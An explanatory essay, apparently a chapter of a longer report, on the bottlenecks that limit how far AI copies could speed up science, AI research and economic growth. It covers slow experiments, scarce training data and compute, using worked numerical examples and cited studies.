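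When feedback is slow or expensive, someone has to choose which ideas to test. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,099 real research proposals to see whether models can recognize unsound methods. They warn that without a reliable filter, agents may simply pursue flawed methods on a larger scale.

Suppose copies of a model propose 10,000 ideas, ten of which are good, and a proper test of each idea takes 40 hours on a chip that costs $2.50 an hour. Testing everything costs $1 million, or $100,000 for each good idea. A judge who correctly classifies 60% of both good and bad ideas would pass six good ones and about 4,000 bad ones, which lowers the cost to about $67,000 per good idea. A judge who is right 77% of the time would lower it to about $30,000. (*TASTE* measured choices between pairs, so these percentages are only illustrative.)

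Doubling the number of copies would double the number of both good and bad ideas, so finding each good idea would cost the same. Better judgment and cheaper tests both lower that cost. If a program could reliably test each idea for one cent, a company could test 10,000 ideas for $100 and would hardly need anyone to judge which were worth testing.

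## Experiments and data that take time to collect

No program can reliably test a cancer drug for one cent, because somebody has to give the drug to patients and wait for the results. Human cells in a dish usually take about a day to divide, however many researchers are studying them. An astronomer who suspects that a planet takes twelve years to circle its star has to keep observing for about twelve years to see a full orbit. A million copies of her could plan the observations better and analyse them faster, but they could not shorten the wait.

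Some delays come from a shortage of equipment. Ten telescopes can gather as much light from a faint galaxy in one night as one telescope gathers in ten. Money can shorten this kind of delay, but extra researchers can't unless they find a way to make telescopes cheaper. Other delays, such as waiting for a planet to complete its orbit, can't be shortened.

### Amodei's limiting factors

An air force with too few planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), applies this idea to thinking. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposes that people estimate the "marginal returns to intelligence": how much extra intelligence would help with a task, and how soon. The essay lists five things that can limit those returns:

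- **Speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machines and people react at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but too little data from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
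- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out many shortcuts.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Later, researchers might find ways around all of them except the laws of physics, for example by learning from cell cultures what they now learn from live animals, or by building a bigger particle accelerator.

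In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei imagines millions of AI instances, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He guesses that they could make biology's most important discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He thinks a century of progress in one year is much less likely, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat and revise them.

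Part of the argument is about the number of researchers, though this scenario also changes their quality and speed. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the progress in biology. Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so separate groups could pursue them at once. Some also came later than they needed to. Biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes, which extra researchers might have noticed sooner.

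However, Amodei also observes that the same few people tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, and takes this as a sign of skill. If so, a thousand copies of one of those people would help far more than a thousand copies of an average biologist. (Success also brings money and good colleagues, which may explain some of the repetition.)

### Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) turned Amodei's question into a mathematical model of a laboratory with a fixed budget and a set of tasks, some for machines and some for people. How much AI speeds up the laboratory's progress depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

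Jones measures the strength of bottlenecks with a number θ (theta), which determines how to average the outputs of different tasks. At θ = 1 it is an ordinary average, so brilliant work on one task can make up for slow work on another. At θ = −1 it is a harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, and stays low if any important part stays low. In an earlier study, Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a typical value of about −1. They measured differences between people on a team, so the value for machines could be different. Tadepalli's main estimate of how easily tasks substitute for one another corresponds to a θ of about −0.64, which means slightly weaker bottlenecks.

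Jones also sees signs in past improvements that bottlenecks are strong. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, greatly improved one part of drug design, but on its own it does little to speed up the rest.

Let s be the share of research spending that goes on machines, and h the fraction of today's human tasks that still need people after AI has taken over the others. If machines became unlimitedly productive and θ is −1, then

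maximum speedup = 1 / (h (1 − s))²

Jones sets s at one-third, roughly the share of research spending in rich countries that does not go on staff.

| Share of today's human tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25× |
| 25% | 4× |
| 50% | 9× |
| 90% | 225× |

These limits apply to both cheap copies and more intelligent ones, because the model depends only on how much work a dollar buys. Free copies of an AI that can take over 25% of the human tasks could therefore speed up research at most fourfold. Even this limit is generous, because the table assumes that the productivity of microscopes, accelerators and other equipment also becomes unlimited. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks, the 2.25 in the first row falls to 1.44.

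Amdahl's law would give only 1.5 in the first row. Jones's figure is the square of that because, when the machine tasks cost almost nothing, the laboratory can spend the savings on speeding up the other tasks. This makes sense if the other tasks are human work, because the laboratory can hire more people. But no amount of money makes a patient respond faster, so the smaller figure is right for that kind of delay.

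### A drug programme in numbers

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop. The company's scientists spend two years on thinking: choosing a target in the body, designing compounds and analysing results. Laboratory and animal experiments take another two. Trials take six, with three spent recruiting patients and three monitoring them. The company then gets enough AI researchers to do the thinking a hundred times as fast.

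| Stage | Today | Thinking 100 times as fast | And a drug that works twice as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and design | 2 years | 1 week | 1 week |
| Laboratory and animal experiments | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Recruiting patients | 3 years | 3 years | 9 months |
| Following patients | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| Total | 10 years | 8 years | 5 years 9 months |
| Speedup | | 1.25× | 1.7× |

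Making the thinking a thousand times as fast would save less than another week. If the thinking also accounts for 20% of the company's spending, Jones's formula gives a maximum speedup of about 1.6 instead of 1.25. The company would reach this by spending its savings on the other stages, for example by recruiting patients at more hospitals. But spending more can't shorten the three years of follow-up. If spending a quarter more makes the laboratory work and the recruiting a quarter faster, the programme takes about seven years, a speedup of 1.4.

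The last column of the table reflects one of Amodei's more persuasive arguments, that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and only a very large trial can distinguish so small a benefit from chance. The number of patients needed falls with the square of the benefit, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks it could have taken about two. Shortening trials in this way depends on first finding drugs that work that well.

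Extra researchers could help by preparing more candidate treatments to test at the same time. Suppose each candidate has a one-in-ten chance of succeeding and takes eight years to develop and test. Trying them one after another would take an average of eighty years to produce a success, while trying ten at once gives a 65% chance of at least one success within eight years. That is a far bigger gain than faster thinking gives any one programme. The 65% figure assumes that the candidates succeed or fail independently, which is a less safe assumption if copies of one model chose them all. Each trial also needs its own patients, and a rare disease may not have enough for even two trials.

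### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematicians hardly have to wait for the outside world. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. An equally brilliant idea for treating Alzheimer's disease would still need years of trials.

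*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts the feedback available in mathematics and biomedicine. AI systems have improved on decades-old results in mathematics by scoring huge numbers of candidates, which can be checked easily and immediately. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and it usually answers only part of the question, so an AI system that learns from such tests gets few results, and they are late and noisy. Zitnik proposes that AI systems review their hypotheses as results come in, with a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose which experiments to run. This would reduce the time between experiments, but each experiment would still take as long to run.

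Other fields lie in between. Jones expects very productive AI to speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because they consist almost entirely of thinking, and drug development and particle physics much less. Even mathematicians may have to wait for one another to review proofs. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) reports that its system Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week, and one of its researchers warns of "proof indigestion" as AI produces proofs faster than people can review them. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but somebody still has to understand it to build on its ideas.

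Successes like the Riemann proof don't show whether progress came from having more researchers or more able ones. Zvi Mowshowitz's account, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". That sounds more like one very able mind than a large number of ordinary ones. Nobody knows whether a million copies of a model from 2024 could have found the same proof, and I. J. Good's cleverer machine would benefit from instant checking as much as the copies would. Mathematics shows how fast research can go when it doesn't have to wait for experiments, whatever the source of the ideas.

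### What scientists say about their bottlenecks

If AI speeds up thinking more than experiments, untested ideas should pile up, and there are signs that this has started. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, drew on a survey of scientists, 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they spent most of that time on more research.

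Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the survey's 637 scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as physical experiments or data collection, over the past two years. 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking the AI's work.

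These figures are the scientists' own estimates. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so keen users of AI may be overrepresented. A growing backlog is also weak evidence of lost discoveries, because an AI system can add a hundred poor hypotheses to it as easily as one good one. Still, we would expect the backlog to grow if ideas have become easier to produce but tests have not become easier to run. The time saved is also modest. For a scientist who works forty-five hours a week, seven extra hours of research add about a sixth.

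Scientists mostly use general-purpose AI for desk work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic scientists, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu told Gamble that discovery still depends on kinds of work that AI may not yet do well. The Stanford scientist James Zou told Hall that laboratories have changed less because existing automated laboratories mostly do certain chemistry experiments and can be extremely expensive, and because experiments on animals are much harder to automate.

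### Automated laboratories

Automated laboratories use robots to run experiments, and often use AI to choose them. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes a visit to one of the best known, the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Its robots mix powders, bake them in furnaces and scan the products with X-rays. An AI agent then interprets the results and proposes the next round. Sisson reports that the laboratory completes this cycle about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

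Meyer notes in *AI accelerating scientific discovery* that the A-Lab attempted to make 58 materials in 17 days, or between three and four a day. Its robots presumably reach this rate by working all night and handling many samples at once, since its furnaces are no faster than anyone else's. Kosmos, an AI system whose experiments are all computations, can do 200 runs in half a day.

Robots also get stuck. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty container can stop the whole A-Lab until a graduate student, alerted by the system, tries to fix the problem remotely. Misread results are a worse problem. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. Each result at the A-Lab helps determine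 the next experiment, so a wrong interpretation can lead to many wasted experiments.

AI agents are getting better at this part. Liu, Isbrandt and Katzenburg (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let an agent request measurements in an automated chemistry laboratory, within limits that people set. It interpreted the results, identified failed experiments and ranked a set of oxidants, which are chemicals that take electrons from other chemicals. Its ranking matched one from a conventional program, and chemists confirmed its interpretations. An agent like this could save the hours between an experiment finishing and someone reading the results.

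*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites a study in which skill at answering scientific questions did not reliably carry over to laboratory work. It also attributes much of the independence of today's automated laboratories to scheduling software, well-calibrated instruments and routines for handling errors. A company that can copy an AI model in minutes still has to buy, install and calibrate every instrument.

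Gemini has also directed real equipment. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes how Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents, worked with a partly automated reactor that grows thin films from hot gases. Co-Scientist designed a safe way to make MXenes, a family of very thin metal compounds. The reactor produced a layered material similar to a known MXene, although the researchers have yet to confirm its atomic structure. Co-Scientist also adapted recipes for three one-layer semiconductors to the laboratory's equipment in minutes, and each grew on the first attempt. People already knew how to grow these semiconductors, so this is better evidence of skill at adjusting recipes than of discovery. Still, succeeding on the first attempt saved the reactor time that repeat runs would have taken.

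In a simpler demonstration, described in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), agents running a preview of Gemini 4 worked with food colouring and water. They controlled a robot that measures out liquids, an instrument that reads their colour and a mechanical arm that carries samples between the two. This tests whether agents can operate the machines, which they must do before they can use them to make discoveries.

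A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* expects AI to run physical experiments at least ten times as fast through humanlike robots as through people. This could well be true of moving samples and measuring liquids, but cells would still take a day to divide. In the drug programme, once AI has sped up the thinking, halving the two years of laboratory and animal experiments would shorten the total from eight years to seven, and even eliminating them would leave six years of trials.

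### Getting more from each experiment

Researchers can get answers sooner from slow experiments by choosing them better. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, which takes about three weeks to form visible colonies. Testing the compounds one at a time would take almost thirty years on average. If a researcher can mix many compounds in one dish, she can test half of the list at once and see whether the bacteria die. Each test halves the list, so she can find the compound in ten tests, or thirty weeks.

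She can do better still by numbering the compounds in binary. She prepares ten dishes, one for each binary digit, and adds a compound to a dish if its number has a 1 in that place. After three weeks, the dishes with no living bacteria show which digits are 1s in the number of the compound that works. If the compounds don't interfere with one another, this design cuts the number of dishes from 1,000 to ten, but the bacteria still take three weeks to grow.

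The same principle applies to real problems, although they are messier. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) notes that choosing experiments better can reduce the number needed to reach a target, even with the same machinery. In an example described by Google DeepMind, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a kind of scarring. Peltz picked two drugs and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. This result is encouraging but provides very little evidence, because if two of the five drugs were going to work, there would be a 30% chance that both were among Co-Scientist's three by luck alone.

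Better ideas can also save researchers years of testing wrong ones. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some drug-resistant bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to spread resistance to new species. Co-Scientist ranked the same explanation first after two days, without access to the team's unpublished results. If the team had received this suggestion at the start, they could have skipped several dead ends, but they would still have had to do the experiments that confirmed it.

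Simulation can sometimes replace an experiment. AlphaFold often gives a good prediction of a protein's shape without months of laboratory work, but it could learn to do so only because experimenters had already worked out the shapes of many thousands of proteins. Nobody has comparable data on how whole patients respond to new drugs. Hall reports that as experiments get more complex, so do the models that simulate them, and that data to train those models is scarce. Amodei's limit on predicting chaotic systems applies however good the model is.

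*Self-Building Labs* (2026) describes an AI agent that builds a virtual copy of a laboratory from photographs and product manuals, then tests each procedure there before the real robots perform it. These tests can prevent collisions and spills, and so avoid some of the stoppages that interrupt automated experiments, but they can't show how an unfamiliar reaction will turn out.

Running many experiments at once helps when the delay comes from waiting for enough events. Suppose a vaccine trial needs 150 infections to show whether the vaccine works, and 0.5% of participants catch the disease each month. A trial with 3,000 people takes ten months, and one with 30,000 takes one month. But the larger trial can't show after one month whether protection lasts two years, or whether a side effect appears after three years. Parallel experiments also help little when answering a question takes twenty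 steps, each of which depends on the one before.

Old data is available immediately. A team of AI agents went through existing results from mouse brains in 32 minutes, and the CRISPR example suggests that the literature contains other overlooked clues. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs tend to come in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science.

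How much AI can still find in existing research depends on what scientists recorded and shared. *AI for Science*, a 2023 essay from Codon, cites a study of 221 survey experiments in social science, in which 62% of those with strong results reached a journal, compared with 20% of those that found nothing. The essay also reports that results from about half of clinical trials are never published, and that only 6.8% of authors who say their data is available on request provide it. Having more AIs read the literature won't recover experiments that nobody wrote up. Patterns found in old data also often need to be tested with new experiments.

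In the drug programme, the three years spent following patients are the hardest to shorten. Researchers can sometimes use an early sign, such as a change in the blood after six months, in place of the outcome that matters. Amodei thinks reliable signs of this kind may be the most important requirement for developing drugs against ageing, whose effects take decades to appear. But researchers first have to show that the early sign predicts the later outcome. Data from old trials can show this if researchers measured both. Otherwise, they have to follow one group of patients for the full period before they can shorten later trials.

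## Training data and computing power in AI research

Experiments in AI research are computer programs, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to divide or patients to recover. Copied researchers could therefore speed up AI research before medicine, which is why forecasts of a software intelligence explosion start with AI research. But training a new AI model also requires data and chips, which adding researchers does not provide.

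### Four ways that data could run short

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes shortages of data quantity, quality and coverage. A company short of quantity needs more examples of a kind it already has, such as encyclopedia articles. A company short of quality needs better examples of the same skills, such as expert solutions to hard maths problems. A company short of coverage has no examples of the skill it wants to train. It may have thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of how anyone built them.

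Forethought also divides future progress into three phases. In the first, companies continue much as they do now until AI matches people at AI research. In the second, a software intelligence explosion takes place inside a data centre. In the third, AI learns the other jobs in the economy. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay the first phase, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little that demonstrates research taste. It is more optimistic about the other two phases, for which it considers four possible bottlenecks.

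One objection is that AI might need millions of examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. Forethought replies that automated researchers would first invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. A thousand people in each job could then record their screens and wear cameras for four months, which would provide about 300 years of experience. Another doubt is whether a method developed on computer tasks would work in messier settings. Forethought answers that learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's learning method worked for both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, also works for images, sound and robots. These examples are encouraging, but they may not be typical, because these methods became famous for transferring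 well.

Companies might also refuse to share their data. Forethought expects AI developers to offer them very high prices, or a model that no competitor can use, but concedes that bargaining could still fail. In its example, three sandwich companies could earn $9 in total if all sold their data, but if only two sold, the third would earn $4. At least one company must receive $3 or less from an agreement among all three, so that company would earn more by refusing to sell.

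Another possible bottleneck is that past progress relied on exponential growth in training data, which can't continue. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a finding that about four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fade quickly. Forethought replies that better software means getting the same ability from less data and less computing power, and that researchers can use the same data in every experiment. This is a good answer to the concern about the quantity of data, but Forethought acknowledges that much of what looks like better software may be better data.

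Improving training data gets harder once AI surpasses the best human experts. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for AI to learn from, but developers can't hire experts to demonstrate work that no expert can do. Forethought replies that people can often set and check problems they can't solve, and that an AI system can think for a long time to produce a better answer than it would normally give, then learn from that answer. Both methods would continue to work above the human level, though more slowly and at greater cost.

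The last bottleneck, which Forethought calls a "paradigm tax", arises when AI invents new techniques. Today's models can work with the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs about it, but a successor invented by AI would start with no such literature. Adding the inventors' own reports to the next model's training data would not be enough, because current models learn too slowly from a few documents. AI systems would have to write a large and varied literature themselves, and such text often teaches models less well than human writing. Copying could eventually give AI an advantage over people in learning new techniques, because thousands of copies could practise a technique at once and together gain ten years' experience within a month of its invention.

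### Whether data would only slow an acceleration

Forethought concludes that data problems would slow a software intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they more than doubled its length. In its example, an explosion takes four months to get from human-level AI to somewhat superhuman AI, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step take 50% longer, the first takes six months and the second takes six weeks, which is still four times as fast.

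This works only if the handicap stays roughly constant. If the problems made the first step 50% longer but the second six times as long, both steps would take six months and the acceleration would disappear. The handicap could grow because each generation's work is further from anything people have written or can check, or it could shrink as learning methods improve. Forethought's argument makes continued acceleration plausible, but no one has measured how the handicap changes above the human level.

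The conclusion also assumes that AI can find a learning method that needs far fewer examples. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million tokens by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 50,000 to a million times as many.

Making models bigger would not close this gap. Patel's argument uses a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 for a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text:

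loss = E + P/N^0.34 + Q/D^0.28

N and D are again the numbers of weights and training tokens, and E, P and Q are constants. When a company divides its computing power optimally between model size and data, the P term is about 0.82 times as large as the Q term. An infinitely large model would remove the P term, so the Q term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. The company could then reach the same loss with 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data. This improvement is tiny compared with the human advantage.

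Better training methods can also replace some data with computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates that larger models, repeated passes over the same data and combinations of separately trained models could together match its baseline with about 5.2 times less data. In one test on maths data, the reduction was 17.5-fold. But *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that repeated or paraphrased text becomes less useful as a company adds more of it. Reducing data use in these ways also requires extra computing power, which a software intelligence explosion by definition does not have.

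The best reason to expect a much better learning method is that human brains already have one. Some people object that evolution did most of our training in advance, but Patel replies that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, too little to store the knowledge in a large model, so people must learn most of what they know during their lives. The human example shows that such learning is possible, but not that automated researchers would discover how to do it within months. Forethought is unsure how much language models' data efficiency has improved. Model instances learn quickly from documents in their working memory, though Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models seem to struggle to learn from experience at a complex board game.

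A reader of Forethought's essay pointed out that research taste in a fast-moving field may itself depend on learning quickly from few examples. If so, AI researchers and all their copies would lack one of the abilities they most needed to invent the better method. Forethought expects that, until late in the process, people will keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data. This could help, but those people would work no faster than they do now.

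### Skill that comes only from practice

An AI that needs fewer examples still needs some, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that most fields have none. The internet contains a lot of writing about running companies and negotiating, but hardly any complete records of people doing these things. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself. Reed compares training on descriptions to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasive advice about the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

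Reed doubts that simulations can supply the missing practice, because AI systems can't tell whether a simulation is accurate without access to the real activity. Some of the relevant facts may not exist yet, such as how customers will react to a product nobody has sold. An isolated data centre could therefore produce models that score ever better on tests without becoming much more useful. As evidence, Reed notes that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic grading on the programming test SWE-bench.

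This is a strong objection to the idea that AI could leave the data centre already able to do every job. It is weaker against Forethought, which also expects AI to learn most jobs from new recordings after the explosion. The two sides disagree mainly about how much practice AI would need and whether researchers could develop a good learning method without it. Forethought suggests developing methods on some computer tasks and testing them on very different ones, such as an accounting program or the game *World of Warcraft*. That would be a good test of transfer between computer tasks, but confirming the result would still require testing on some real work.

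AI research is also the field where Reed's argument is weakest, since AI companies do this work every day and can record it. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Reed says that AI research still includes many skills that come only from experience, such as coordinating dozens of projects, running huge computing clusters and making chips. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, AI would need months of recordings and its first attempt to learn from them would fail. An explosion in software alone would require all of these skills except chipmaking.

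Examples of long projects may be the hardest kind of research data to find. Papers and finished programs are plentiful, but they leave out most of the decisions, abandoned ideas and messages that led to them. A thousand people could record tens of thousands of ten-minute tasks a day, but only two thousand six-month tasks a year. AI instances could generate records of long projects much faster, but people or experiments would still have to establish which projects had gone well. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has kept growing quickly, so either training on short tasks develops much of the skill needed for long ones or companies have found enough long examples.

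When data comes from ordinary work, automation can begin quickly but take a very long time to finish. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which doing a task produces data that makes machines better at it and sometimes at related tasks. With a fixed stock of machines, the share of tasks done by people eventually falls as a power of time. If that share were inversely proportional to time and took ten years to reach 10%, it would take another ninety to reach 1%. The model helps explain why people could still be doing a few poorly recorded tasks long after the rest are automated, though a learning method as efficient as a person's could greatly shorten the delay.

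### Experiments and researchers need the same chips

Many of Forethought's proposed solutions to data shortages use computing power, because AI systems have to think at length to produce better examples, write new literatures and practise new techniques. Transformer mentions guesses that generating data already takes about 20% of AI companies' computing power. The same chips also have to run the AI researchers and their experiments, most of which involve training a model with some change to see whether it improves.

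Suppose a company has 50,000 chips for experiments, and each experiment uses 100 of them for a day. The company can run 500 experiments a day. A thousand human researchers could each run one every two days, while a million AI researchers could each run one about every five and a half years. Using some of the 50,000 chips to run the researchers would make the wait longer. The extra researchers could still help by choosing better experiments and learning more from the results.

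*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs. It also quotes OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%, but AI systems doing research are evidently starting to compete seriously for chips.

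### Two estimates of how far labour can replace computing

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. They collected figures on wages, staff and computing from 2014 to 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between labour and computing power rather than between different research tasks. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company that minimizes its costs uses σ% more of it per researcher.

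When σ is above 1, plentiful researchers can largely make up for scarce computing. When it is below 1, progress reaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are, and Whitfill and Wu consider a software intelligence explosion implausible in that case. One of their two main estimates of σ is above 1 and the other is below it.

| What researchers need | Estimated σ | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
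| Computing power of any kind | 2.58 | Labour can replace much of it |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | Labour can replace almost none of them |

(A value below zero is impossible in the model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

The estimates disagree because computing became cheaper while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. As chip prices fell, companies used far more computing per employee, as one would expect if computing can easily replace staff. But the largest models grew even faster than chip prices fell, so experiments near that size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as if they couldn't do without these experiments.

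Whitfill and Wu had better data for the first estimate, but they point out that if it were correct, accounting for the size of the largest training runs should not have changed the result. The first estimate is also sensitive to how computing prices are calculated. A different method lowers it to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1, while the second estimate stays close to zero.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. The data include only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one-third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that implies a far higher ratio. If the true ratio was constant, getting it wrong would not matter, but if it changed over the years, the second estimate could be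 badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest giving randomly chosen research teams different amounts of labour and computing, perhaps with AI instances as the extra labour.

The exact value matters a great deal just below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a σ equivalent to about 0.83 and finds that unlimited AI labour could then speed up progress about 30-fold. The same figure follows if labour and computing matter equally at the start and λ is 1, because the maximum speedup is then

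2^(σ / (1 − σ))

This gives only 2 when σ is 0.5, but about 500 when σ is 0.9. So if computing power eventually becomes a bottleneck, progress could first speed up greatly or hardly at all, depending on σ.

### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about an almost pure case of copying. In the scenario, 30 copies replace each employee. They have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much research labour. The copies have their own computing power, and the supply for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate.

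Most of the researchers thought the time and computing needed for experiments would be the main constraint. They expected progress to become roughly two to twenty times as fast. The most cautious estimate was three years of progress in two years, and the most optimistic was sixty years of progress in three. With a λ of 0.5, the growth equation would give a 30-fold speedup, more than any of them expected. Their estimates correspond to a λ between about 0.1 and 0.44, although they reflect waiting for experiments as well as duplication of effort.

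The five researchers disagreed most about how much computing extra thinking could save. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. One researcher thought companies already used their chips very efficiently for large experiments, while another expected large gains from better coordination among copies. The sample was small and probably unrepresentative, as all five came from the interviewers' own professional networks, and the interviews took place in March 2024, before AI agents did much research. Still, the researchers had run such experiments themselves, and even the optimists expected a speedup far below 900-fold.

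### Methods that work only at large scale

Small experiments can replace large ones only if their results hold at larger scales. One interviewee pointed out that training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A researcher who tested the idea only on the small models could have wrongly abandoned it. Extra researchers might learn to predict which ideas will work at larger scales, but they would need results from some large experiments to do so.

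The best improvements may also depend on continued growth in computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods made training about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models, but 2.5 times as efficient for the largest. Over five years, those rates compound to about an eightfold gain for small models and a nearly hundredfold gain for the largest. If companies had kept their models small, many of their new methods would have helped them much less.

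This creates a problem for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, which assume that software would keep improving at its past rate with a fixed supply of chips. Forethought accepts that progress might be only half as fast if computing power for training stopped growing, which would also halve the estimated returns to research. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for efficiency returns would fall to about 0.54, well below the threshold of 1. Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 would become 0.5 to 2. Forethought therefore thinks this constraint could very plausibly prevent an explosion, but classifies it as a shortage of computing power rather than data.

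## From faster research to faster economic growth

A software intelligence explosion has to manage with a fixed supply of chips. An economy does not, because people can spend part of what they produce on more chips and power stations, and therefore on more copies. Karnofsky thinks this could make economic growth explosive. The argument, which Karnofsky illustrates with the Duplicator, a machine that copies people, has four steps:

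1. Output pays for copies.
2. The copies have ideas.
3. The ideas raise output per person.
4. The extra output pays for more copies, who have more ideas, so growth keeps accelerating.

### Three years of the loop

In Karnofsky's example, 100 people make 100 units of goods a year, and every 10 units buy one copy. Each person's ideas raise everyone's productivity by 0.05%, so 100 people raise it by 5%.

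| Year | People | Output per person | Total output | Copies bought | Rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 10 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 110 | 1.05 | 115.5 | 11.6 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 121.6 | 1.11 | 134.6 | 13.5 | 6.1% |

Output rises by 15.5% from the first year to the second and by 16.6% from the second to the third. By the tenth year it is growing by about 33% a year, and in the sixteenth year output is about two and a half times what it was in the fifteenth.

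Output would grow forever at 5% a year without copying, or at 10% a year with copying but no new ideas. Growth accelerates only when the economy has both copying and new ideas, because more productive people can afford more copies and a larger population has more ideas.

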